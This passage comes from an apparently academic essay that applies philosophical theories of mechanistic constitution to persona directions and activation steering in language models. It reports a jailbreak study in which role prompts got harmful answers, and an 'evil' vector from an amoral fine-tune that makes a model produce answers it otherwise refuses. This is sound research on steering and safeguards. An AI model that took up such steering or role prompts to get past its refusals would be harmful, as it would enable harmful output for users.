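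Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in general when values overlap or when two activities are of the same kind. Their condition also applies only to the component. A mystic prompt changes more in the activations than the projection, so steering at a perfectly matched strength may still combine a mystic's projection with an Assistant's remaining activations. The result could be off-distribution, a state the network never reaches on ordinary text.

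### Causal betweenness and the parts that the tests miss

The four conditions describe evidence that a part is a component. According to Craver and colleagues, the part is a component because of its causal betweenness, meaning that ψin helps to produce the part's activity, φ, which in turn helps to produce ψout. This explains why the tests work. Activation tests the link from ψin to φ, inhibition and stimulation test the link from φ to ψout, and matching checks that both links involve the same values of φ.

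Hans Reichenbach proposed a definition of betweenness in terms of probability in 1956. Roughly, *B* lies between *A* and *C* if

P(*C* | *B*) > P(*C* | *A*) and P(*C* | *A* and *B*) = P(*C* | *B*)

The equation means that once we know whether *B* happened, *A* adds no information about *C*. Wesley Salmon objected that a causal chain can make its own outcome less likely. For example, if a shot goes in off the referee's head, the bounce is part of how the goal came about even if it lowered the chances of a goal. Craver and colleagues accept the objection and require a continuous process of production, but they leave open exactly what production is.

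Reichenbach's equation still helps separate the component claim from the whole-basis claim. If one projection were the whole basis of a character, the prompt would make no further difference once the projection was fixed. Betweenness requires only that part of the prompt's effect pass through the component.

Craver and colleagues present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, because some components fail it, such as a kidney. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, so an inhibition experiment detects nothing unless it puts the body under strain. An experiment could miss a component of a language model in the same way if the model represents its character in more than one place.

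Their other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the part that holds the spindle on which the pedals turn. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, so the bracket passes the inhibition test. But changing the bracket can't drive a bicycle along a flat road, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so it fails the stimulation and activation tests. Craver and colleagues think that every mechanism depends on such stable structures. A language model's weights are an obvious case, because the character depends on them but no prompt alters them. A researcher who counted only what passes all four tests would leave out the weights, which are the main thing that persists from one conversation to the next.

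### Baumgartner and Casini's critique

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the repair abandons the original criterion's purpose. Craver wanted constitution to be a relation distinct from causation, in which whole and part depend on each other. In the new theory, φ depends on ψin and ψout depends on φ, but none of them depends on the whole. The whole is now the relation between input and output, and changing the input doesn't change that relation. For example, tapping a worm's head produces one instance of its response to taps, but changing the response itself would require something like rewiring the worm's brain.

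The same distinction applies to characters. A model can be described as a function *f* that maps each prompt *x* to the probabilities of the possible answers. A role prompt changes *x* but not *f*. Fine-tuning changes *f*, and so does a steering vector applied to every prompt. If "the Assistant" means what the model tends to do across all prompts, then telling it to be a pirate only reveals one more value of *f* and does not intervene on the Assistant.

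Craver and colleagues could concede much of this, since they themselves describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation. This is a problem mainly for philosophers who wanted constitutive explanation to be a separate kind of explanation. Kistler adds that the theory paradoxically eliminates levels and leaves only causal chains at some fundamental level. Both consequences are acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know which activations mediate a prompt's effects.

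The more serious complaint in practice is that the theory can't show that something is not a component. If a candidate fails one of the four conditions, we can't conclude anything about whether it is a component. Baumgartner and Casini point out that this biases the debate over extended cognition, where philosophers disagree about whether devices outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. The criterion can sometimes support the view that they can, but never the opposing view. Research on persona directions would have the same bias, because successful experiments could add directions to the list of components but failed experiments could not remove any.

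Their last objection is that "between" has at least three possible meanings. If φ only has to lie on a causal path from ψin to ψout, the criterion requires more than is necessary. Activation shows that ψin affects φ, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that φ affects ψout, so one of the three experiments is redundant and matching has no purpose.

Matching makes sense if betweenness requires an actual process, in which ψin produces a value of φ and that same value produces ψout. For example, finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. If the drug can't bring testosterone below that level, there is a path from the drug to hair growth but no actual process along it. But on this reading, the four conditions are not enough. Baumgartner and Casini prove this with a system in which the input always switches on a part Ω, while the behaviour of the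 candidate Φ depends on the background.

| Background | What switches Φ on | What produces the output | Test that Φ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the background itself | Ω and Φ together | inhibition |
| 2 | only the experimenter | Φ | stimulation |
| 3 | the input | Ω | activation |

Φ passes every test, and its values match because it is "on" each time. But there is no background in which the input affects the output through Φ. Someone could make this mistake with a persona direction by testing removal on long conversations, steering on questions like "Who are you?", and prompting on requests for advice. Running all the experiments on the same prompts avoids this mistake.

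Baumgartner and Casini also recommend a more direct test from the causal literature. The experimenter changes the input while holding Ω at the value it would have had without the change, and sees whether the output still responds. In a network, the corresponding state at the chosen layer is

*h* = *p*(mystic prompt) *v* + *h*⊥(neutral prompt)

A matched steering experiment produces this when the researcher starts from the neutral prompt. If the reply to the same question turns mystical, some of the mystic prompt's influence can run through the projection, at least in that background. So matched steering can be good evidence of betweenness, provided the matched value comes from the same question rather than from an average over other questions.

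The remaining interpretation also counts conditions that regulate the process from outside, which would explain why Craver and colleagues include the bottom bracket. Baumgartner and Casini reply that pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket isn't causally between pedalling and moving. If standing conditions count anyway, so do gravity and moderate temperatures. The natural way to exclude those is to accept only parts of the bicycle, but the new theory dropped the requirement that a component be part of some acting thing. If restored, that requirement would be easy to apply to a language model, since everyone can tell the network from the data centre's cooling fans, but it would still admit every weight on which the answer depends.

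### Constitution as an unbreakable coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, no de-coupling, starts from the argument that every cause of a whole is also a cause of at least one of its components. On their theory, constitution requires that there be no intervention that changes the whole but leaves all its components unchanged. This differs from causation, which requires that a suitable intervention exist.

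In the 2025 version, a part Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon Ψ if and only if some set of variables *V* contains Ψ and also a smaller set **Φ** = {Φ₁, …, Φₙ} that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: whatever happens when the variables in **Φ** take particular values is a part, in space and time, of an occurrence of Ψ.
- Coupling: whatever causes Ψ in *V* also causes at least one member of **Φ**, by a separate path.
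- Minimality: removing any one variable from **Φ** would break the coupling.
- No de-coupling: the coupling survives every addition of further variables to *V*.

Baumgartner and Casini illustrate constitution with a moving car. The running engine, the transmission and the turning wheels are components of its movement. The air conditioning and the ashtray are not, even though the engine also drives the air conditioning. Minimality is meant to exclude such parts. A coupled set remains coupled when the ashtray is added, but the set was already coupled without it.

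Under this theory, both kidneys are components, because each belongs to some minimal coupled set, though perhaps not the same one. The bottom bracket is not a component, because it has no causes in common with the bicycle's movement. A language model's weights probably aren't components either, if the activity is playing a character in one answer. Role prompts change the character without changing the weights, so a coupled set has to include activations. Fine-tuning that changes the character also changes activations, so the set doesn't need to include the weights too.

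No single experiment can show that the conditions hold, even under ideal circumstances, because the last condition covers causes that nobody has tried yet. A negative verdict is just as provisional, because even if a cause breaks the coupling of one set, a particular member of that set may belong to another set whose coupling can't be broken.

Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, defend the theory by showing that research on memory has this pattern. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons after intense stimulation, and many neuroscientists have considered it a mechanism of memory. Early studies found that rats given AP5, a drug that blocks potentiation, learned a water maze poorly. Later researchers first trained rats in one maze without the drug, and those rats could then learn a maze in another room while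 on it. Potentiation was blocked in both cases but learning was impaired only in the first, so the coupling seemed to break. However, the drug may have hurt the untrained rats by impairing their movements. The link held in other experiments. Mice that lacked the relevant receptor in only one small brain region showed no potentiation there and were poor at spatial learning.

Şerban and Holm think that the theory explains why neuroscientists keep asking for more experiments and hesitate to call potentiation the memory mechanism. They also acknowledge that the evidence for constitution is always indirect, that nobody can try every possible intervention, and that the theory is coarser than the philosopher Jens Harbecke's rules of inference. These limits also apply to language models, although trying a thousand prompts takes far less work than training a thousand rats.

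### Looking for a character that changes while the projection doesn't

Applied to a persona direction, no de-coupling tells the researcher to look for a change of character that leaves the projection unchanged. This needs a tolerance. Almost any change to a prompt will shift a projection slightly, so on a literal reading even a random direction would be coupled to the character under every prompt. A reasonable tolerance ε would be the amount by which the projection varies among answers from the same character. The researcher then looks for two prompts *x* and *x*′ such that

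character(*x*) ≠ character(*x*′) and |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

Measuring the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, avoids another confound. Once the opening words of two answers differ, the network is processing different text, and later projections may differ for that reason alone. A direction that merely tracked the text would then look coupled to the character.

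Lu and colleagues' angel and demon, which behave differently at a similar distance from the Assistant, come close to being such a pair. A clear case would show that the projection isn't a coupled set by itself, though it could still belong to one. The researcher would then add a direction that separates angels from demons and look for a change of character that moves neither projection. If a long search found no such change for a larger set of directions, they would drop each direction in turn and search again. If new exceptions appeared when the Assistant Axis was left out, its projection would provisionally count as a component, because the axis would be contributing something that the other directions didn't.

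Prompts alone may never expose a by-product that always accompanies the character, but steering along a different direction might. Adding a vector at right angles to *v* leaves the projection onto *v* unchanged at that layer, so if the character changes at once, something other than the projection changed it. It would be quicker to clamp the projection at its Assistant value and then prompt for a pirate. If the pirate appeared, that would count strongly against the whole-basis claim. It would be weaker evidence of de-coupling, because the prompt would still be pushing on the projection while the clamp cancelled the push.

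### A single decisive intervention

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, try to avoid the open-ended search. They accept that interventions on mechanisms are fat-handed, but restrict the interventions so that one success would be conclusive. An intervention on a part is horizontally surgical if it causes the part to change, any change it causes in the whole happens at the same time, and it directly changes at most one behaviour on each level below the whole.

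They use an amplifier to explain the restrictions. Applying a voltage amplifies the signal and warms a heat sink, but the heat sink warms only after the transistor has acted, so the changes aren't simultaneous. A hammer blow might smash a transistor and a disconnected heat sink and change the amplification at the same moment, but the hammer directly affects two parts on one level.

The proof that the restrictions suffice assumes that every change in a whole involves a simultaneous change in some component on each lower level. Suppose a horizontally surgical intervention changes the whole and a part that is not a component. Some component on the part's level must have changed at the same time. Simultaneous changes can't cause one another, so the intervention must have changed both parts directly. But then it wasn't horizontally surgical, so the part must be a component.

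Like the hammer, a role prompt changes a great many activations at once. Steering looks more promising because it changes the layer's activations only along *v*. That counts as one change if we describe the layer in terms of *v*, but it may be thousands if we use the individual numbers in the residual stream. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that the variables are not gerrymandered and that everyone can recognize gerrymandered ones in advance. That's reasonable for transistors, but one question the experiment was meant to settle is whether a persona direction is a natural unit of the network or an artificial combination.

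Timing is another obstacle, because the reply appears only after later layers have processed the steered activation. A change in the text therefore can't be simultaneous with a change in the projection. Kistler objects more generally that detecting several activities at the same moment isn't standard scientific practice, and that the account doesn't suit mechanisms whose parts act in chains or in parallel. A transformer has both arrangements, with its layers in a chain and many directions in parallel within each layer.

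### Single events and averages

Craver and colleagues define causal betweenness as a relation among particular events, such as one tap, one firing and one retreat. They say the account still has to be extended to types of event. Baumgartner and Casini respond that the experimental conditions already concern types, because Woodward's tools apply to variables that can take different values on different occasions, not to one-time events.

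The gap matters for persona directions because they are averages over many answers. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the Assistant's activation and a role's activation on question *i*. Each difference splits into the mean and a remainder:

*d*ᵢ = *d̄* + *e*ᵢ

The remainders *e*ᵢ average zero across the questions, but any one of them can be large. Suppose the characters differ along a unit vector *a* on half the questions, and along a unit vector *b* at right angles to it on the other half. The mean then points halfway between *a* and *b*, with a cosine of about 0.71 with each, but the characters don't differ along the mean itself on any question. Steering with the mean might still change the character on every question, because it contains some of *a* and some of *b*. But it would be false to conclude that the mean direction is a component of the process in any particular answer.

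The opposite error is to generalise from one striking transcript. A matched pair of runs, with and without steering, shows only whether the projection made a difference to that answer. Even an average effect over many prompts can mislead, because it may come from a few answers that changed completely or from many that changed a little. Researchers should therefore also report how often the character changed.

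The table sets out what each theory requires, with the 2007 criterion for comparison.

| Theory | What the experimenter has to show | Experiment on a persona direction | If the experiment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability (Craver 2007) | Changing the part changes the whole, and changing the whole changes the part | Steer and grade the reply; change the role prompt and measure the projection | Not a component if both directions fail; disputed if only one does |
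| Matched experiments (Craver and colleagues) | Preventing the part's activity alters the outcome, producing it brings the outcome about, and the starting conditions evoke it, at overlapping values | Remove, steer and prompt on the same questions, with the steered projection inside the range that prompts produce | Nothing follows |
| No de-coupling (Baumgartner and Casini) | No cause changes the whole without changing some member of a minimal set of parts | Search for a change of character that moves no projection in the set, then drop each direction and search again | That set fails, but the direction may belong to another |
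| Horizontal surgicality (Baumgartner and colleagues) | One intervention changes the whole and the part simultaneously, and directly changes nothing else on the part's level | Steer along one direction at one layer and detect an immediate change of character | Nothing follows from one failure |

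## Steering experiments: what adding the direction shows

Steering is the most common experiment on persona directions, and in Craver and colleagues' theory it is the stimulation test. A clear effect is good evidence that the projection causes the behaviour. People often infer more than that, for example that the direction picks out the character, that the model ordinarily produces the character in this way, or that no other direction would have had the same effect.

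### How researchers apply the vector

Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, but studies differ in the layers and token positions they steer. Lu and colleagues add the vector at one middle layer and at every token position, so the steering continues for as long as the model generates text. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, add their vectors at every layer but only at the last token of the prompt, so the steering happens once and affects most of the answer only if the network attends to that position later.

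Coefficients from different studies aren't comparable because they are scaled differently. Lu and colleagues measure theirs against the average length of the residual stream on ordinary chats, at the layer where they add the direction. Others add multiples of the raw difference between two averages, so a coefficient of 1 adds the whole gap the prompts produced.

### The Assistant Axis at moderate strengths

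Lu and colleagues' role test covers 50 roles, with 1,000 combinations of role prompt and question for each model at each steering strength. When they steered moderately away from the Assistant, all three models replied more often as another speaker, but the kind of speaker differed by model. Llama did this most often, split evenly between human and nonhuman speakers. Gemma rarely replied as a human and more often as a nonhuman speaker. Qwen was the most likely to reply as a person with a past, such as an economist born in São Paulo.

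The nonhuman share is harder to interpret because a reply counted as nonhuman if the speaker took on the role without mentioning being an AI and without clearly pretending to be human. Some of the increase could come from the model dropping its usual disclaimer. A dropped disclaimer can't explain the human replies, which include invented names, birthplaces and careers.

Lu and colleagues also tested steering towards the Assistant, using 1,100 pairs of a role prompt and a question from an existing set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its own rules. Each role was likely to go along with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model saw the question alone. Steering lowered the harmful rate significantly, while refusals rose slightly in some models. Usually the model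 still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. When Llama was given the role of an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators with steering. The judge graded only harm, so the test doesn't show whether the boycott answer came from the Assistant or from a milder activist.

Lu and colleagues also extracted the axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions, which have no trained Assistant. They gave each base model openings such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. More self-descriptions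 included words like "friendly" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that later training added the association with being an AI. The vector's effect depends on the weights as well as the prompt, since it pushes a finished model towards an AI assistant and a base model towards a human therapist.

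### Ratings and choices in economic games

All of these results depend on another model's judgement of a text. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) also counted how much money the model gave away.

To find a direction for altruism, Sun and Zhang gave 50 moral dilemmas to Qwen 2.5-7B under five prefixes that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs of answers in which the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50, then averaged the differences between the two answers' activations at layer 20 of 28.

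The model then played six games. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. For each answer, Sun and Zhang recorded a rating from GPT-4.1-mini, the projection onto the altruism vector, and the choice itself. Prefixes that encouraged altruism raised both the ratings and the projections. Steering also changed the choices. In the Dictator Game, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a coefficient of 3.

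Steering away from altruism worked less well. Choices became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but at more negative coefficients the model offered more money in two of the games. Prefixes that urged selfishness also left ratings and projections about the same as with no prefix. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may not be the opposite end of the altruism direction.

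The ratings and the choices sometimes diverged. In a game where the model compensates a player it has harmed, the altruism rating tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, but the payment rose by only half. The divergence was larger with a forgiveness vector, which raised the forgiveness ratings in every game but made the model's choices less forgiving in several. When deciding how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, its responses tended to express sympathy for the partner and focus on what it might gain by investing.

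Sun and Zhang acknowledge that GPT-4.1-mini helped choose the examples that defined these vectors and then graded the results. The forgiveness vector may therefore partly represent text that GPT-4.1-mini rates as forgiving. Adding the vector does cause forgiving language, but someone who saw only the ratings would wrongly conclude that it also makes the model more willing to trust a partner again.

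### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried steering on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, a judging model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Let *B* be the average score without steering and Δ the average gain at a coefficient of 2.5. They called a trait

- natural if *B* ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10, so the model already shows it;
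- steerable if *B* < 70 and Δ ≥ 10, with scores trending upwards in at least one layer;
- intractable if *B* < 70 and Δ ≤ 10, or if they couldn't obtain a usable vector.

The counts in the table are in the order steerable, natural, intractable.

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 18.4 | 10, 6, 1 | 11.6 |
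| General, such as sarcasm | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 21.4 | 7, 7, 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary teacher, such as patience | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 8.1 | 1, 7, 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 3.8 | 0, 9, 0 | 2.4 |

There are 18 general traits for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector. The largest gains were for exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and hallucination, while helpful, task-oriented traits hardly changed.

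Projections may still play a part in the helpful traits, since a trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points. A researcher could test whether a projection helps sustain such a trait by steering downwards to see whether the trait weakens, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test negative coefficients systematically. The default Assistant probably consists largely of these traits, so we learn least from the audit about the character that most people meet.

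Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B along two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of the general traits. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40, all of which were pairs of steerable traits. The effect of changing one projection can therefore depend on which other projection the researcher is changing.

### Directions that detect a trait better than they produce it

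Frising and Balcells found a gap between detecting a trait and producing it. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and scored each character on the Big Five, the standard dimensions of personality in psychology. They then used linear regression to find the direction in the model's activations at each layer that best predicted each trait score. These directions also separated adjectives that psychologists associate with high scores on a trait from those they associate with low scores.

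Frising and Balcells asked the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half describing an extravert and half an introvert. Steering with a vector built from activations averaged over the prompt reliably moved the choices from one extreme to the other. A vector built from the prompt's last token did not, although last-token directions had separated the adjectives. When the prompt included a description of an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any coefficient they tried. Steering also made little difference to open-ended answers, although they point out that personality is harder to measure there.

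Regression may explain part of this. Suppose one number in the activation equals the trait plus noise, and another equals the noise alone. The best predictor of the trait is the first number minus the second, so regression gives the direction (1, −1). But a change in the trait moves the activation along (1, 0), because only the first number changes. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which later layers may use for something else. Subtracting the average activation for low scorers from the average for high scorers gives (1, 0), because the noise averages out.

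Studies that subtract averages do report better control. According to *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), such vectors change Big Five traits reliably and almost linearly. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of vector on the eight ways of thinking in Carl Jung's typology. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could move the questionnaire score for extraverted feeling between 39.7 and 92.4 out of 100, but the score for extraverted thinking only between 69.8 and 81.5. They searched for the layer and strengths that gave the widest range, so these figures are close to the best case. A questionnaire is also the kind of test on which Frising and Balcells's vectors worked.

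### The causal claim

In a successful steering experiment, the researcher keeps the prompt and weights fixed, shifts the activations' projection onto the persona direction, and sees the text change. By Woodward's definition, the projection is then a cause of the measured feature of the text, for the prompts, network and steering strengths tested.

This conclusion doesn't require a comparison with random vectors. If a random vector of the same length had the same effect, the projection onto the persona direction would still be a cause, but it would be one of very many, and calling the direction a persona direction would explain nothing. Whether the direction is special matters for the stronger inferences people draw from steering. Zeng and colleagues say they ran no such comparison, so we can't tell whether their gains depended on the particular trait vector or whether any push of that size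 would have produced them.

### Selecting a character or permitting one

In the role test, the prompt gave the speaker's profession, as it did for Alex Carter, so the vector may have selected a character or only made it possible for the model to adopt one.

In Woodward's account of causal specificity, a cause is specific to the extent that its different values lead to different values of the effect, ideally one to one. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the dial is more specific because its many positions correspond to different stations.

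Moderate steering along the Assistant Axis looks more like the switch. The same vector produces an economist when the prompt describes an economist and a software developer when it describes a debugger. The coefficient determines whether the model stays the Assistant, fully becomes the person in the prompt, or turns into a mystic at high strengths. Picking one of 50 roles takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits of information. A control that distinguishes three outcomes supplies at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the prompt has to supply the rest. The kind of speaker also depends on the model, since Qwen tends to take on a human persona and Gemma does not.

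The base-model experiment suggests that the axis does more than turn the Assistant on or off. The vector made speakers such as therapists and consultants more common, even though no prompt told the models to play them. It seems to select a broad family of characters rather than a single one. Researchers could test this on a finished model by omitting the role prompt, steering moderately away from the Assistant, and asking the same questions many times. The vector would be selecting a character if the same one kept answering, but only removing the Assistant if a different one answered on every run.

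Trait vectors change behaviour more gradually, at least over part of their range. The altruism vector changes how much the model gives, and the gifts take many values between $15 and $55. But a level of generosity isn't a character, and it is uncertain whether combining several trait vectors would produce one. Zai and colleagues extracted directions for pairs of Jungian functions and tried to reconstruct each from the directions for its two individual functions. These worked better than the directions for unrelated functions, but no combination of the two could reproduce a substantial part of the pair's direction. They leave open whether the missing part affects behaviour.

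A direction with low specificity can still be a component of a character, just as a car's clutch is part of the transmission even though it doesn't choose the gear. But low specificity counts against the claim that the direction is the character's whole basis, because the same value along the direction occurs with many different characters.

### An artificial route to the same output

If steering makes a model generous, then the altered activation can cause the network to produce generous text. A prompt may make the model generous by a different route, just as a motor can open a garage door without anyone pulling the release cord.

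Craver and colleagues' matching condition is one check on this, and some of the results above may not meet it. The $55 gift came at a coefficient of 3, which adds three times the gap between altruistic and selfish dilemma answers, and the audit's gains came at 2.5. The gap may be larger on other questions, but results at coefficients near 1 would be better evidence about the ordinary process.

The evil vector for gpt-oss-20b is a clearer example. Zeng and colleagues extracted it from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original. In the best setting, the steered model's answers averaged an evil score of 61.6, with wide variation. Without steering, the original model refused prompts asking for such answers, so there were no unsteered evil answers for comparison. The experiment shows that the network can produce this behaviour from the altered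 state, but not that it enters that state by itself.

Frising and Balcells could not cancel the effect of the extravert description by lowering this projection. If the description influenced the model's choices only by raising the projection, lowering it far enough should have worked, so the description may also influence them in another way. But they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and the model could still attend to the description while it wrote. Stronger steering, or steering throughout the response, might have succeeded.

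### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the data available from steering can't single out one direction. They claim that for any steering vector, infinitely many others pointing in different directions would produce the same outputs.

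The argument uses the network's logits, the scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. It has three assumptions. The network must be smooth almost everywhere, so that a small push has a roughly proportional effect. The prompts must be varied enough to bring out different values of the trait. And some pushes at the chosen layer must change the output. The effect of a small push is then

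logits after steering ≈ logits before + α*Jv*

where *J*, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each number of the activation. Now suppose that some nonzero vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, which means that a push along it changes no logit. Such vectors make up the null space of *J*. Then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

so *v* + *v*₀ has the same effect as *v*. Any multiple of *v*₀ would also work, which gives infinitely many vectors.

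For example, suppose an activation consists of three numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*) and the network outputs one of two words. The logit for "ahoy" is *a* + *c*, and the logit for "hello" is *b* + *c*. At the starting activation (1, 1, 1), both logits are 2.

| Vector added | New activation | "Ahoy" | "Hello" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (0, −2, 2) | (1, −1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

The two vectors are at right angles. Adding the first raises the projection onto its own direction by 2, while adding the second leaves that projection unchanged. Both make "ahoy" more likely by exactly the same amount, so nobody could tell from the output which vector the researcher had added.

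The proof requires *J* to have a null space, which the three assumptions don't guarantee. A language model has far more possible tokens than dimensions in its residual stream, so in principle every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have very little effect, which makes the equivalence approximate. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if their difference lies in the null space for every prompt.

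They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed *v* from 50 contrasting pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to *v*, steered with the sum, and compared the outputs with those from *v* alone on 100 new prompts. Classifiers scored the trait, and Cohen's *d* measured the difference in units of the scores' standard deviation. Over ten random vectors per trait, *d* averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. By convention, a *d* below 0.2 is negligible.

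This result is weaker than it looks. The random vectors had length one, while the formula for *v* gives an unscaled average, so they may have been small next to *v*. When Venkatesh and Kurapath matched the lengths and measured the logits directly, the extra vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as *v* did. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. The classifiers may have missed a large change in the output because the change had little to do with the trait.

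Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. Adding the extra vector to *v* changed the logits less than replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the first change to the second was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. But geometry alone predicts a ratio below 1. Two vectors of equal length at right angles differ by √2 times that length, so if the network responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The Qwen results are almost exactly what we'd expect if there were no null space.

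Another test compared *v* with the first principal component of the activations from the same prompts. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but the scores they produced differed by only *d* = 0.19. This could mean that both vectors change sentiment in the same way, or that neither changes it much. We'd need to compare each vector with no steering to tell which.

The general point doesn't depend on these experiments, because many vectors could have the same effect on a trait score, or on a judge's choice between "Assistant" and "human", even if no direction were completely inert. Lu and colleagues found that the first principal component of role space and the Assistant Axis were about equally effective in their interventions, although the two are not identical. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering works, but that its success doesn't justify claiming that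 a vector represents the trait.

Researchers can also measure a model's activations under ordinary prompts, which can rule out some of the vectors that steering can't distinguish. In the example with "ahoy" and "hello", suppose that asking the model to be a pirate raises *a* and doesn't change *b* or *c*. Both vectors still have the same effect on the output, but only (2, 0, 0) puts the network in a state that the pirate prompt also produces. These measurements can't rule out vectors that lie close to the direction in which the prompts move the activations.

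## Side effects and excessive strength in steering experiments

Comparing steered activations with those from ordinary prompts also helps detect two faults in steering experiments. Steering may change other causes of the behaviour along with the projection, and it may move the projection to a value that the model never reaches without steering. Strong steering often has both faults, but they can undermine different conclusions and require different controls.

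### A worked example

Suppose an activation has length 20 and a projection of 2 onto a persona direction *v*. Across ordinary prompts, including role prompts, the projection stays between 0 and 5. A researcher now steers with a coefficient of 12. The part of the activation at right angles to *v* has length √(20² − 2²) ≈ 19.9, and steering leaves it as it was. The projection becomes 14, so the new length is

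√(19.9² + 14²) ≈ 24.3

Before a layer computes its update, the network normalises its input by rescaling a copy of the residual stream to a standard length, so a longer activation shrinks more. In the copy that the next layer reads, everything at right angles to *v* is about 18% smaller than its former size (20/24.3 ≈ 0.82), including any information about the topic of the question and the grammar of the current sentence.

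Suppose a second direction, *w*, tracks bluntness and has a cosine of 0.4 with *v*. Steering adds 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 to the projection onto *w* before normalisation. If that projection was 3, it becomes 7.8. After the 18% reduction from normalisation it is 6.4, still more than twice its original value.

| Coefficient | New projection | New length | Loss at right angles to *v*, after normalisation | Gain in bluntness, before normalisation |
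|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 20.5 | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 14 | 24.3 | 18% | 4.8 |
| 40 | 42 | 46.5 | 57% | 16 |

### Which condition each change breaks

Steering to a projection of 14 violates only the matching condition, which requires steered values to overlap with those that ordinary prompts produce. Woodward's definition lets an experimenter set a cause to any value, so this experiment can still show that the projection affects the text. It can't show that the model ordinarily produces the character through this projection, because ordinary prompts never produce a value of 14.

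The gain in bluntness violates Woodward's conditions for crediting the result to the persona. If the steered answers are rude, later layers may have responded to the projection onto *w*, the bluntness direction, which the added vector changed directly. Although the two directions overlap, they aren't parallel, so an experimenter can raise the projection onto either one while holding the other fixed, as Woodward's test for a direct cause requires.

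The 18% loss is harder to classify. It results from the increase in the projection, so it doesn't bypass the projection, and the narrow claim that the projection affects the text still holds. But adding any vector of similar length would weaken the other components by about as much. If the steered model stops calling itself an AI, its persona may have changed, or everything else in the activation, including the effect of its instructions, may now have less influence. For a claim about the persona, the loss is therefore a change in other causes.

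Side effects and excessive strength can occur separately. A coefficient of 3 keeps the projection in range but still adds 1.2 to bluntness, while a push that avoided *w* could still take the projection out of range, to 14. Better technique can reduce both faults, whereas a role prompt is unavoidably fat-handed.

### Correlated persona directions

A cosine of 0.4 is a moderate assumption. *PERSONA* (2026), which combines trait vectors by adding and scaling them, reports a correlation of 0.601 between its vectors for nervousness and carelessness. If we read that figure as a cosine, every unit of steering towards nervousness adds 0.6 to the projection onto the carelessness vector. When the paper tested this by steering with the nervousness vector alone, carelessness also changed, though by less than nervousness, and the paper concludes that steering remains well targeted. That conclusion is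 fair if the goal is to make a chatbot nervous, but the smaller effect still makes it harder to identify what caused the answers, because steering could also have changed them through carelessness.

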